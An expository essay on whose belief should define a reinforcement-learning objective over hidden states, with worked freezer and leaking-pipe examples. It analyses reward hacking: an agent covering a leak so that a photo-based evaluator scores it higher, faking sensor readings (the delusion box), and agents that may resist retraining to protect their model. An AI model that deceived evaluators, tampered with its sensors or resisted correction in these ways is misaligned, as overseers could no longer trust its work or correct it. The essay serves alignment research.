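# Whose belief defines an objective over hidden states: the agent's, the designer's or the evaluator's

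## Objectives that depend on facts nobody observes

Reinforcement learning scores the behaviour of an agent, a system that chooses actions, with a number called the reward. The agent learns or plans to collect as much reward as it can. Textbook versions of the problem assume that the reward arrives after each action and is correct by definition. That assumption suits a video game with a score on the screen, but not a plumbing repair, because the customer cares whether the joint will hold through the winter and nobody can see that on the day of the repair.

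A hidden state is a fact that the objective depends on and that a party cannot observe directly. Whoever computes the reward without observing that fact has to rely on a belief about it, meaning a probability distribution over the ways the world might be. The agent, its designer and the evaluator each have such a belief. The designer specifies the objective and the model behind it before deployment, while the evaluator, a person or machine, judges the agent's behaviour from its own observations. Their beliefs can differ, and an agent that does well by one may do poorly by another, so choosing a belief is part of choosing the objective.

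### Why rewarding what the sensors show goes wrong

Rewarding an agent for its observations avoids having to specify anyone's beliefs, but the agent can then earn the reward without achieving the intended result. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early catalogue of research problems in the field, gives a well-known example. A cleaning robot is meant to get an office clean, but its camera gives only an imperfect view of part of the office. If the designer rewards the robot for not seeing any messes, it can get a perfect score by shutting off its camera.

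*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a similar failure in a small grid of tiles containing rocks and diamonds. The agent sees four tiles at a time, and the reward depends on how many diamonds appear in the latest observation of a goal area. Some tiles let the agent add a fake diamond to its own view. An agent gets the highest observed reward by filling its view with fakes and then walking to the goal area, without moving any diamonds. The reward function counts observed diamonds, as it was written to, but the agent has changed how observed diamonds relate to real ones.

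In that example, the agent and the reward function use the same camera. This limits the damage a little, because an agent that ruins its own view also loses information it may need later. When the reward depends on a separate set of observations, this restraint disappears, because the agent can spoil the evaluator's view and keep its own.

A reward on observations can work in principle. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* notes that some reward on actions and observations is always equivalent to the true objective, though it is often too complicated to use in practice because it depends on events far apart in time. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* argues that a working reward exists whenever some fixed policy (a rule for choosing actions) reliably does the task. The designer can reward the agent only while its record of actions and observations matches that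 policy. But a designer who knows such a policy hardly needs the agent. In the diamond grid, the designer would have to know to reward one step up, one step right and then stopping.

The problem is rewarding whatever the sensors currently show. The full record can support a better reward if something turns that record into an estimate of the hidden state.

### From a history to a belief

The usual model for this is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It has states, actions and observations, a transition model $T(s' \mid s,a)$ for how actions change the state, an observation model $O(o \mid s',a)$ for what the agent sees afterwards, a reward $r(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ that gives later rewards less weight. The agent receives observations but never the state. Treating observations as states can fail badly, because places that look alike may require different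 actions. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* gives an example in which an agent tries to get from an office to a printer, and every deterministic rule based only on the current observation takes infinitely many steps on average.

The agent needs memory. Its history $h_t$, the actions and observations so far, keeps growing, so the agent condenses it into a belief $b_t(s) = P(s \mid h_t)$. Benchetrit, Lev-Yehudi and colleagues (2025), in *Anytime Incremental ρPOMDP Planning in Continuous Spaces*, describe the belief as a sufficient statistic, meaning that nothing else in the history would help the agent choose better.

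Bayes' rule keeps the belief current. Lauri, Atanasov and colleagues (2016), in *Myopic Policy Bounds for Information Acquisition POMDPs*, write the update in two steps. The agent first predicts what its action $a$ did to the state:

$$b^a(s') = \sum_s T(s' \mid s,a)\, b(s)$$

It then corrects the prediction with the new observation $o$:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(o \mid s',a)\, b^a(s')}{\sum_{s''} O(o \mid s'',a)\, b^a(s'')}$$

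Here $b^a$ is the prior for the new observation, $O$ supplies the likelihood and $b'$ is the posterior.

Suppose an agent looks after a freezer and believes with probability 0.6 that it works. The agent waits an hour. A working freezer breaks down within the hour with probability 0.1, and a broken one stays broken, so the prediction is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. The agent then reads a cheap thermometer. It reads "cold" with probability 0.9 if the freezer works, and with probability 0.3 if it has failed, because the cold lingers. After a cold reading the posterior is

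$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.54}{0.9 \times 0.54 + 0.3 \times 0.46} = \frac{0.486}{0.624} \approx 0.78.$$

After a warm reading, the agent's probability drops to about 0.14. The agent assigns probability 0.624 to a cold reading, and averaging the two posteriors, weighted by the probabilities of the two readings, gives 0.54 again. An agent that updates by Bayes' rule therefore cannot expect a reading to make it more optimistic on average.

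*Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that when the model's parameters are known, the agent can compute its belief and treat that belief as a fully observed state. The problem then becomes an ordinary decision process whose states are beliefs. This doesn't make the computation easier, but it explains how a reward on histories can stand in for a reward on hidden states. But a belief contains no information that the history lacks. If nothing the agent did or saw bears on whether the freezer works, the agent can't find out by computing its belief.

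The posterior also depends on the "known parameters", which have to come from some source. A party with numbers other than the example's 0.1, 0.9 and 0.3, or without the thermometer, would reach a different posterior.

### The true objective and its stand-ins

Let $x$ stand for everything that actually happens in one run, states and actions included, and let $G(x)$ be the return, the discounted sum of rewards over the run. Let $P^\pi$ be the real distribution of runs when the agent follows policy $\pi$. The true-state objective is

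$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P^\pi}\left[G(x)\right].$$

Nobody can compute $G(x)$ for a particular run while part of $x$ stays hidden. The natural repair is to replace it with somebody's estimate. Write $h$ for the agent's history and $e$ for the evaluator's observations, and let $b_A$, $b_D$ and $b_E$ be the beliefs of the agent, the designer and the evaluator about the run:

$$J_A(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{h \sim P^\pi}\left[\mathbb{E}_{x \sim b_A(\cdot \mid h)}[G(x)]\right]$$

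$$J_D(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{h \sim P^\pi}\left[\mathbb{E}_{x \sim b_D(\cdot \mid h)}[G(x)]\right]$$

$$J_E(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{e \sim P^\pi}\left[\mathbb{E}_{x \sim b_E(\cdot \mid e)}[G(x)]\right]$$

In each line the outer average runs over the evidence that the world really produces, and the inner average is what one party makes of that evidence. (An agent that plans ahead has no access to $P^\pi$ and has to use its own model for both.)

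The agent usually has the richest evidence about a run because it has access to its own observations and the exact actions it took. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) goes further and assumes that the agent sees the full state while a human evaluator sees only part of it. But the agent also needs a good model to interpret its evidence, and it does not always learn that model itself. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* considers agents that infer the user's intended reward function from data the user provides. The intended reward never appears in the data, so the agent cannot learn from experience how the data depend on it, and the designer has to specify that likelihood. The agent and designer may therefore start with the same model and diverge only as the agent learns.

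The designer's evidence is what it knows before the run about the environment, the task and the tools. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) distinguish two kinds of uncertainty a designer can have. Empirical uncertainty is ignorance of how the environment works. Specification uncertainty can remain even when the designer knows how the environment works, because writing down a correct model takes time and effort that the designer may not have spent. In their account, a designer can have specification uncertainty even about its own preferences.

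A designer's belief can enter an objective in two ways that are easy to confuse. $J_D$ applies the designer's model to the history that the agent has gathered, typically by running the model as software on the agent's logs. The designer need never see the logs. A forecast made before deployment works differently:

$$V_D(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim D}\left[\mathbb{E}_{x \sim P_M^\pi}[G(x)]\right]$$

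Here $M$ ranges over the worlds the designer considers possible, $D$ is the designer's prior over them, and $P_M^\pi$ is the distribution of runs in world $M$. The performance measure of Marklund and colleagues is of this type. It averages over the dynamics, the starting state, the reward function and whichever policy the design process produces, and it fixes the expectation before the designer begins to deliberate.

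If the designer wrote the freezer model above, the designer's forecast probability that the freezer will be working after an hour is 0.54, whatever the thermometer later reads. The same model applied to the agent's history gives 0.78 after a cold reading and 0.14 after a warm one. The designer can use the forecast to rank two designs before anyone builds them, but not to reward a good run of a policy over a bad one, since both runs get the same number.

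The evaluator typically has the least to go on. In the examples of Lang and colleagues it reads a log file, and a log that never mentions a certain software package may mean that the agent did not try to install it, or that the agent tried, failed and suppressed the error message. This evaluator sees no actions, which changes Bayes' rule in an important way. The agent's prediction step uses the action it took. An evaluator has to average over the actions the agent might have taken:

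$$b_E(s',\pi \mid e,o) \;\propto\; O(o \mid s') \sum_s \left[\sum_a T(s' \mid s,a)\,\pi(a \mid s)\right] b_E(s,\pi \mid e)$$

This is the update in Lang and colleagues' appendix, reduced to the latest state, with $o$ as the evaluator's newest observation. Unlike the agent's own update, it includes a prior over policies. This prior is a policy assumption, meaning what a party assumes about how the agent behaves, and two evaluators with the same log and the same understanding of computers can still disagree because of it. Lang and colleagues' results don't require the evaluator's belief to come from this update and allow it to be any probability distribution. $J_E$ is the quantity they call $J_{\text{obs}}$.

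### Averages and other functions of a belief

$J_A$, $J_D$ and $J_E$ all take a reward on states and average it with somebody's probabilities. For a single step this gives

$$\rho(b,a) = \sum_s r(s,a)\, b(s),$$

which is linear in the belief: moving a tenth of the probability from "broken" to "working" adds the same amount wherever one starts.

A belief-based reward can also take other forms. Lauri and colleagues, who study robots that gather information, subtract a weighted measure of uncertainty, such as entropy, from the expected reward, so the robot gets more reward when its belief is sharply peaked. *No Compromise in Solution Quality* (2023) likewise adds an information term to an expected state reward. Benchetrit and colleagues use the general ρPOMDP model, in which the reward may be any function of the belief.

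In the freezer example, the value of reading the thermometer depends on which function of the agent's belief is rewarded. If the reward is the agent's probability that the freezer works, the expected reward is 0.54 with or without the reading. If the agent is rewarded for confidence, meaning the larger of the two probabilities, the reading raises the expected reward from 0.54 to about 0.81. With a threshold, the reading can either help or hurt. If the agent earns 1 whenever its belief in a working freezer exceeds 0.75, it earns nothing without the thermometer and 0.624 on average with it. If the threshold is 0.5, the agent already earns 1 before looking, so the reading can only reduce its reward.

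Information is still useful under a linear reward, because an agent that learns of a breakdown can move the food. *Convex Is Back* (2025) builds on the general fact that the value of acting optimally in a POMDP is a convex function of the belief, so the average value of a spread of better-informed beliefs is at least the value of their average. Under the linear reward, the agent benefits from information only by acting on it, whereas the confidence reward is higher whenever the agent is better informed.

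Averaging a state reward over a belief differs from rewarding confidence even when the belief is perfect. The average gives the correct expected return, while a confidence reward is highest when the agent is certain, even if it is certain that the food has spoiled. A proposal to "reward the belief" therefore doesn't specify which function of the belief to use, or whose belief.

### The leaking pipe

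One small example is enough to compare the objectives. An agent must fix a leaking pipe and can do so in two ways. It earns 1 if the pipe is fixed and 0 otherwise, minus the cost of the work.

| Action | Cost | Probability that the pipe is fixed | What the photo shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proper repair | 0.3 | 0.9 | Dry if the repair works, wet if it fails |
| Cover-up | 0.1 | 0.2 | Dry in either case |

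The hidden state is whether the pipe is really fixed. The table gives the true probabilities, which may differ from those in any party's model. The agent knows which job it did and what the job cost. The evaluator sees only a single photo taken afterwards.

Only a failed repair produces a wet photo, so an evaluator who sees one can be certain that the repair failed. A dry photo may come from a successful repair, a cover that happened to stop the leak, or a cover over a pipe that is still leaking. To judge how likely each of these is, the evaluator needs a policy assumption about how often an agent like this one covers a leak instead of repairing it.

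## When the three definitions agree and how they come apart

A dry photo causes the evaluator no error on average if the evaluator knows the agent's policy. If it knows that the agent always covers leaks, it gives every pipe a 0.2 chance of being fixed. This estimate is wrong for each job, since a pipe is either fixed or not, but it gives the correct average return over many jobs. The agent's and designer's estimates are also right on average when their models are correct. $J_A$, $J_D$ and $J_E$ then all equal $J$, even though the three parties have seen quite different things.

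### Why a correct belief gives the correct average

The reason is the law of total expectation. If one sorts runs into groups, takes the average return in each group, and then averages those averages with each group weighted by its size, the result is the overall average. A party's evidence sorts runs in just this way. Let $e$ be what some party has seen, and suppose its belief $b(x \mid e)$ equals $P^\pi(x \mid e)$, the real distribution of runs among those that produce $e$. Then

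$$\mathbb{E}_{e \sim P^\pi}\left[\mathbb{E}_{x \sim P^\pi(\cdot \mid e)}[G(x)]\right] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P^\pi}[G(x)] = J(\pi).$$

The more $e$ reveals, the more a party's estimates spread out, but their mean stays the same, just as the two freezer posteriors averaged back to 0.54.

The equality requires the reward to be linear in the belief. A bonus for passing a confidence threshold makes it fail even for a perfect reasoner. The party must also have the right prior and likelihood and apply Bayes' rule without error. The evaluator needs the right policy too, because it doesn't see the agent's actions. Neither the agent nor a designer's model running on the agent's history needs the policy.

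Lang and colleagues prove the evaluator's version in an appendix. Their evaluator knows the starting distribution, the transition model, the observation model and the policy. It can therefore work out how states follow one another under that policy, and the problem becomes a hidden Markov model, a chain of unseen states that each give off an observation. Write $B^\pi(x' \mid e)$ for the evaluator's posterior in this model. The objective is

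$$J_E(\pi) = \sum_x P^\pi(x) \sum_e P(e \mid x) \sum_{x'} B^\pi(x' \mid e)\, G(x').$$

From left to right, the world produces a run $x$, the run produces evidence $e$, and the evaluator considers the runs $x'$ that could have produced $e$ and scores those. Reordering the sums brings together everything that involves the real run:

$$J_E(\pi) = \sum_{x'} \left[\sum_e B^\pi(x' \mid e) \sum_x P(e \mid x)\, P^\pi(x)\right] G(x').$$

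The innermost sum is the total probability of the evidence $e$. An evaluator who knows the policy and the dynamics assigns $e$ the same probability, $B^\pi(e)$. If the evaluator assumed the wrong policy, the two probabilities could differ, and the proof would fail at this step. Bayes' rule then turns $B^\pi(x' \mid e)\,B^\pi(e)$ into $P^\pi(x')\,P(e \mid x')$. Summing $P(e \mid x')$ over all possible evidence gives 1, because every run produces some evidence. This leaves $\sum_{x'} P^\pi(x')\,G(x')$, which is $J(\pi)$.

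Lang and colleagues call these assumptions unrealistic and build no other result on this one. They also note that such an evaluator could give correct feedback without observing anything, by estimating the policy's expected return. In the pipe example, the evaluator could score a repairing agent 0.6 and a covering agent 0.1 without looking at the photo.

A bigger difficulty is that $B^\pi$ changes with $\pi$. In their standard definition, the evaluator does not know the policy, so it interprets a given log the same way whichever policy produced it. The training method they study, reinforcement learning from human feedback, infers one return function from human comparisons and then looks for a policy that scores well on it. The same log therefore gets the same score under every policy considered, whereas the agreement result requires the evaluator's interpretation of the log to change with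 the policy.

### The pipe as the evaluator sees it

The table of actions gives a proper repair a true value of 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 and a cover-up a true value of 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, so the agent should repair.

Now take an evaluator who reads a dry photo as an 0.8 chance that the pipe is fixed and a wet photo as no chance. It judges only whether the pipe is fixed. The agent pays its own costs, and the evaluator doesn't see them, since the bill would give away which job the agent had done. A repair produces a dry photo 90% of the time and a cover-up always does, so

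$$J_E(\text{repair}) = 0.9 \times 0.8 - 0.3 = 0.42, \qquad J_E(\text{cover-up}) = 0.8 - 0.1 = 0.7.$$

The cover-up wins.

It would be natural to put this down to a gullible evaluator, but 0.8 is the exact posterior of somebody with a reasonable-sounding view of plumbers. Suppose the evaluator assumes that agents do an honest repair with probability $q$ and cover the leak otherwise. After a dry photo, Bayes' rule gives

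$$P(\text{fixed} \mid \text{dry}) = \frac{0.9q + 0.2(1-q)}{0.9q + (1-q)},$$

and this equals 0.8 when $q = 10/13$, or about 77%. It is easier to see with 130 jobs. Agents repair 100 pipes and cover 30. The repairs yield 90 dry photos and the cover-ups 30, which makes 120. Behind those 120 photos are 90 pipes fixed by repair and 6 that the cover happened to stop, and 96 out of 120 is 0.8. (If the evaluator has to estimate the cost from the photo as well, the scores become 0.465 for the repair and 0.55 for the cover-up, with the same winner.)

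Across those 130 jobs the evaluator is right on average. It undervalues each of the 100 repairs by 0.18 and overvalues each of the 30 cover-ups by 0.6, so its errors total 18 in each direction. Lang and colleagues show that for any policy the gap $J_E - J$ equals the evaluator's average overestimate minus its average underestimate, and they use this identity to prove their theorem on how such training fails. The two averages cancel in the mixed population, but training then selects the policy with the highest score, which covers up on every job and leaves only the overestimates.

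Perhaps the evaluator should simply be more suspicious. The table gives the scores under three policy assumptions.

| Assumed share of honest repairs | Reading of a dry photo | Score for repair | Score for cover-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.2 | −0.12 | 0.1 |
| 77% | 0.8 | 0.42 | 0.7 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

A more suspicious evaluator gives both actions lower scores but doesn't change their order. If the evaluator reads every dry photo as a probability $d$, the repair earns $0.9d - 0.3$ and the cover-up earns $d - 0.1$, so the cover-up always scores higher by $0.2 + 0.1d$. The cover-up has a smaller deduction and never produces a wet photo, so no fixed reading of the photo can make the repair score higher. Lang and colleagues give an abstract example with the same structure. Two of three actions normally look alike to the human, and the best action occasionally leads to an outcome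 that looks different. No matter how the human compares the two observations, training settles on one of the two worse actions.

An evaluator who knows the policy recovers the true values, because it interprets a dry photo differently under each policy. If the agent repairs, a dry photo proves success, and the score is 0.9 × 1 − 0.3 = 0.6. If the agent covers, the probability of success given a dry photo is 0.2, and the score is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. These are the repair score from the bottom row of the table and the cover-up score from the top row.

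The evaluator also has to know when the agent changes its policy. Otherwise, even a perfectly accurate belief about the agent's current behaviour can discourage it from improving. Suppose the agent covers every leak, and the evaluator has correctly learned to assign 0.2 to a dry photo. If the agent tries a few proper repairs, it averages −0.12 on them instead of the 0.1 it gets for covering, so it learns to stop repairing. An evaluator who knew about those repairs would have scored them at 0.6.

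### Mistakes the agent and the designer make in good faith

An agent rewarded on its own belief knows which job it did, so it doesn't have to assume a policy. But it can still be wrong about how well a job works. Suppose it believes that cover-ups stop the leak 85% of the time, when the true rate is 20%, with everything else unchanged. Then $J_A$ is 0.85 − 0.1 = 0.75 for the cover-up and 0.6 for the repair. The agent covers the leak and sincerely expects the customer to be happy, although the true value of the cover-up is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1.

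The photo doesn't change this agent's belief, because a covered pipe looks dry whether or not it leaks. The photo is equally likely either way, so the posterior stays at 0.85. If the agent had instead wrongly believed that only half of repairs work, the photo would have shown after each job whether the repair had worked. Which mistaken beliefs an agent keeps depends on what its own actions allow it to observe, and covering a leak hides the evidence that covering doesn't work.

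The designer can be wrong because their model omits something. Suppose the job is in an old building where corrosion has thinned the pipes, so only 30% of repairs hold. The agent can also replace the whole section, which works 95% of the time and costs 0.5. The designer's model leaves out corrosion and puts the success rate of a repair at 0.9. Under that model, repair is worth 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 and replacement is worth 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45, so the designer prefers repair. The repair is actually worth 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.

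Running the model on the agent's logs may or may not correct this forecast. If the corroded joints leak at once, 70% of the photos come out wet, the model counts those repairs as failures, and $J_D$ for repair falls to its true value of 0. The designer had the wrong prior for the repair's success, and the photos corrected it. But corrosion may be slower. Suppose 90% of the joints are dry on the day, as the model predicts, and two thirds of those fail over the winter. The model counts every repair with a dry photo as a success, so $J_D$ stays at 0.6. Here the designer is also wrong about what a dry photo means, and more photos of the same kind can't correct that.

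### Where the differences come from

The pipe examples contain three sources of error. The agent who trusts cover-ups has a wrong prior, the designer who overlooks slow corrosion has a wrong likelihood as well, and the evaluator who reads a dry photo as 0.8 relies on a policy assumption that stops being true once training begins. The parties also have different evidence, which alone makes them disagree about particular runs but leaves the three objectives equal as long as everything else is right.

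Evidence still matters, because a party that sees less relies more on its assumptions. An itemised bill would show the evaluator which job the agent had done. The evaluator would then give the correct scores of 0.6 and 0.1 even if it were still wrong about how often agents cover leaks, because that estimate would no longer affect the calculation.

Parties can also resolve differences in evidence by talking. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (Liang, 2022) presents Robert Aumann's 1976 theorem, which concerns two people who start from a common prior and receive different information. If their posteriors for an event are common knowledge (each knows the other's, knows that the other knows, and so on without end), those posteriors must be equal. John Geanakoplos and Heracles Polemarchakis later showed that the two can reach equal posteriors by announcing their posteriors back and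 forth a finite number of times.

In the pipe example, one round of announcements is enough for the evaluator and the agent to agree. The evaluator sees a dry photo and announces 0.8, while the agent, which has covered the leak, announces 0.2. In their shared model, only a cover-up leads to 0.2 after a dry photo, so the evaluator infers the cover-up and also moves to 0.2. This assumes that the agent is honest and that the two share a common prior. An agent that sincerely believes covering a leak fixes it would announce 0.85, and discussing what it did to the pipe wouldn't change that number.

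People can reach agreement this way and still leave evidence unused. In one of Liang's examples, there are four equally likely states, and the question is whether the state is 1 or 4. One person learns that it is 1 or 2, and the other learns that it is 1 or 3. Both announce a probability of one half, so they agree immediately and the exchange ends. If they had shared their evidence instead of only their probabilities, both would have known that the state was 1.

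Knowing that two parties differ isn't enough to tell which ingredient is wrong. One evaluator might assume that agents always repair leaks. Another might expect many cover-ups but wrongly think that the camera can see a leak through any cover. Both are certain that a dry photo means success, and both score the repair at 0.6 and the cover-up at 0.9. They judge every job identically, but the first needs to learn that agents sometimes cover up leaks, while the second needs to learn that a cover can hide a leak from the camera.

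### Whether more data would settle it

The usual hope is that such differences disappear once the parties have watched enough jobs. The classic result supporting this is a 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* sets it out for two observers who follow the same stream of data indefinitely, starting from different probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the whole stream. The theorem requires $Q$ to be absolutely continuous with respect to $P$, which means that any event with probability zero under $P$ also has probability zero under $Q$. The observers' forecasts of the entire remaining future then merge, in the sense that the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any future event shrinks to zero with probability one under $Q$.

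The last phrase limits what the theorem guarantees. *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) explains that, under the Bayesian reading, one forecaster believes that the two sets of forecasts will converge. This describes the forecaster's expectations, which may be wrong. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) shows that the condition on impossible events is essentially necessary for merging.

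The pipe case raises two further problems. The parties don't see the same stream of data, and the theorem is about future data, while the objective depends on the hidden state. Suppose two observers both know that the agent covers every leak, but one thinks covers work 85% of the time and the other thinks 20%. They agree from the first day that the next photo will be dry, so no number of dry photos will bring them to agree about the pipes.

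In that example the photos carry no information, but the problem can persist even when the data are informative and the parties are nearly sure how to read them, as Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) show in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*. In their model, two people watch the same infinite series of signals about a state that never changes. If each is certain how often each signal appears in each state, and those frequencies differ between the states, both learn the truth and therefore agree. The paper replaces that certainty with a small amount of doubt.

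Their binary example can be restated with a moisture sensor on a pipe that is either fixed or leaking. Two people read the sensor every hour. The first gives the pipe a 1/3 chance of being fixed and is 99.9% sure that the sensor's accuracy is within half a percentage point of 75%. The second gives the pipe a 2/3 chance of being fixed and is 99.9% sure that the accuracy is within half a percentage point of 78%. Each assigns the remaining 0.1% to the possibility that the accuracy could be anything.

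Suppose that in the long run 75% of the readings are dry. The first person expects this share from a fixed pipe and becomes practically certain that the pipe is fixed. The second person expects about 78% from a fixed pipe and about 22% from a leaking one, so they conclude that the sensor is uninformative, the 0.1% possibility, and stay at 2/3. If the share settles at 78%, the second person becomes certain and the first stays at 1/3. If it settles anywhere else, both usually keep their priors. Their final beliefs are at least about 1/3 apart at every long-run share, yet they agree on how often the next readings will be dry, as Blackwell and Dubins would lead one to expect.

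Oddly, each person is almost sure of learning the truth and almost sure that the other won't. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that this holds generally. As doubt about how to read the signals shrinks to nothing, each party's confidence that it will learn the state approaches certainty. But for every model in which the parties are certain how to read the signals, there is some form of vanishingly small doubt under which both expect to keep disagreeing substantially, even if they start out expecting the same signal frequencies.

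"Some form" is an important qualification, because the theorem doesn't imply that a little doubt normally leads to lasting disagreement. In another of the paper's examples, the two parties expect slightly different frequencies, and the outcome depends on how quickly each party's probabilities fall away from the frequency it expects. Agreement survives if they fall off as fast as a normal distribution, but not if they have the fatter tails of a Pareto or $t$-distribution. Fat tails arise when somebody is unsure how unsure to be, so they are not unusual. The paper also has a more encouraging result for anyone with limited data. When the doubt is small enough and the corresponding model without doubt leads to agreement, the parties' beliefs come close together, stay close for a long stretch, and drift apart only later, if at all. An evaluator with a few thousand well-understood sensor readings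 may therefore never reach the point where beliefs diverge.

These theorems help least with the policy assumption. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that the distribution of signals in each state stays the same, which is reasonable for a damp sensor. But an agent in training changes its policy in response to its scores, and this changes what a dry photo means. The evaluator's records may correctly show that 80% of last year's dry photos came from pipes that were fixed. If the agent has since learned to cover every leak, only 20% of this year's dry photos come from fixed pipes.

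## The case for the agent's posterior

The simplest argument for computing the reward from the agent's own posterior is that the agent usually has the most evidence and can interpret it without assuming a particular policy. If its model of the pipe is correct, its estimates stay correct even when training changes how often it covers leaks.

The agent also plans with its posterior, whatever the reward is. If the reward comes from someone else's belief, the agent can expect a pipe to leak and still expect a high reward for the job. Using the agent's own posterior for the reward avoids this, because the agent then expects little reward from work it expects to fail. An agent that knowingly covers a leak scores the job at 0.1, even if the photo looks good.

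### The delusion box

The best-known argument for the agent's belief concerns agents that fake their own sensor readings. In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau described what they called the delusion box. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* summarises it as a box that a highly capable agent builds around itself and the program that computes its reward, which gives the agent complete control over the program's inputs. The same paper gives a more modest example, in which a self-driving car discovers a fault in its GPS receiver that lets it appear to be at its destination, and then stops driving.

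Bill Hibbard's solution, proposed in 2012, was to define the agent's utility on its learned model of the world instead of on its observations. The agent still needs observations to keep the model accurate, but its utility no longer depends on them directly.

The freezer example shows why this removes the gain from faking. After an hour, the agent believes with probability 0.54 that the freezer works. Suppose it holds an ice pack against the thermometer, which then reads "cold" whether or not the freezer works. The likelihood of a cold reading is 1 in both cases, so it cancels out of Bayes' rule:

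$$\frac{1 \times 0.54}{1 \times 0.54 + 1 \times 0.46} = 0.54.$$

If the agent earned 1 for every cold reading, the ice pack would raise its average reward from 0.624 to 1. If it instead earns its own probability that the freezer works, its reward averages 0.54 with or without the ice pack, but using the ice pack deprives it of a reading that might have led it to move the food.

This assumes that the agent's model includes the effect of the ice pack. If the model treats the reading as an ordinary one, the agent's belief rises to 0.78, and a second reading straight afterwards raises it to 0.91. Whether the agent exploits this mistake depends on how it chooses its actions. A planner that uses the same faulty model to predict the reading expects "cold" with probability 0.624, so it expects its belief to average 0.54 and predicts no gain from using the ice pack. An agent that learns by trial and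 error can find the gain without predicting it. It tries the ice pack, receives a reward of 0.78 instead of the average of 0.54 from ordinary readings, and does it again. An agent that plans with its belief is therefore much better protected against faking than one that simply receives a reward computed from it.

### Whether the agent leaves its own model alone

An agent that can't gain by faking a reading might still gain by changing the model that interprets its readings. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* analyses this possibility for agents that plan with a model that predicts future observations from past actions and observations. The model's belief state may be a probability distribution over hidden states or the internal activity of a neural network. A separate reward function turns the belief state into a number.

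Two models can encode the same belief differently, which is a problem for a reward defined on the agent's belief. In the paper's example, the agent is 90% confident that the hidden state is 1 rather than 2. One model represents this as (0.9, 0.1) and another as (0.1, 0.9). Suppose that state 1 means "the pipe is fixed" and that the reward is the first number in the pair. With the first model, the agent gets a reward of 0.9 when it is 90% sure it has fixed the pipe. If retraining swaps the order, it gets only 0.1 for the same pipe and the same confidence, and would get more reward by breaking the pipe.

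An agent may foresee that retraining will change what its later self tries to achieve. The paper calls this time-inconsistency and considers two agent designs for dealing with it.

A "TI-considering" agent judges the future by its current predictive model but expects its later self to act on the new one. Under the paper's Claim 8, such an agent may have an instrumental goal to preserve its predictive model, as a way of getting reward. It might resist retraining even if the new model would be more accurate. If it also plans around changes to the reward function, it could instead accept the new model and rewrite the reward function to match.

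A "TI-ignoring" agent plans as if its current model will choose all its later actions. Its designers can also make it assume that its later selves won't treat later models as information about the world. Under Claim 9, this agent has no instrumental goal to influence its predictive model, so it doesn't resist retraining and has nothing to gain from corrupting its own beliefs. The drawback is that it plans on an assumption that is false whenever somebody retrains it.

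Claim 8 establishes only that an instrumental goal *may* exist, while Claim 9 rules one out. This difference follows from the paper's use of causal influence diagrams, which are graphs with arrows running from causes to effects. An agent can have an instrumental goal to influence something only if that thing lies on a chain of arrows from the agent's action to its reward. Even if it does, influencing it may be worthless.

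Both claims assume that the predictive model is private and that the reward function is fixed, meaning the agent can't rewrite the program that scores its beliefs. For agents that can, the paper recommends a method it traces to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2007 work, in which the agent scores every future it imagines with its current reward function. A plan to install a function that gives higher scores then gains nothing, because the agent doesn't use the new function to judge the plan.

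A private model affects the world only through the agent's actions, but the assumption of privacy fails if people can read the model and respond to what they find. An agent whose customers inspect its beliefs could benefit from holding beliefs that please them. The paper makes a similar point about reward functions, which an agent might change to convince others that it will cooperate. Privacy is also an awkward requirement for developers, who have good reasons to monitor a capable agent's internal states and to stop the agent if they find something alarming.

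### Interpreting the belief state

Even if the agent leaves its model alone, the designer has to write a reward function that interprets the belief state correctly. This is easy when the belief state is a labelled list of probabilities. In a neural network it may be thousands of unlabelled numbers, and the designer has to work out which patterns mean that the pipe is fixed. If the reward function also gives high scores to patterns that mean something else, the agent can exploit the error by producing those patterns, much as it might otherwise have exploited the camera.

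*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* argues that an agent with no reason to tamper with its model preserves a stable relationship between the world and its belief states, so the designer can, at least in principle, interpret those states. This is a fair answer to the worry about tampering, but ordinary training also changes the model. After each change, the designer has to check that the reward function still relies on a correct interpretation of the belief states.

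The belief state also has to contain the relevant fact. Training a model to predict observations encourages it to represent something only if it could affect a later observation. The diamond grid meets this condition. The agent starts with a clear view, and all the fakes disappear if it tries to add a fifth, so a model that keeps track of the real diamonds behind the fakes will make better predictions. The pipe may not meet the condition, because if the agent never returns after taking the photo, a fixed pipe and a covered leak produce the same later observations. Training then does not encourage the model to distinguish them.

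The designer can give reward only when the belief state assigns a high probability to the job having succeeded. The agent then has a reason to take off the cover and test the joint, if a test exists and the model can represent its result.

The paper derives its claims from diagrams and provides pseudocode, but it reports no experiments with belief-based rewards. It identifies practical algorithms and empirical tests as the next step.

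### Paying the agent to find out

Planning researchers had already been rewarding agents for their beliefs for a different reason, which was to make them gather information. Mauricio Araya-López and colleagues introduced the ρ-POMDP in 2010. As Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for ρ-POMDPs*, present it, the agent maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \left(R(s_t,a_t) + \rho(b_t)\right)\right],$$

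where $R$ is the ordinary reward on states and actions and $\rho$ is a function of the agent's belief. The belief reward here supplements the ordinary reward instead of replacing it. If $\rho$ is convex, as negative entropy is, the value of acting optimally remains a convex function of the belief, so planners can adapt methods developed for ordinary POMDPs.

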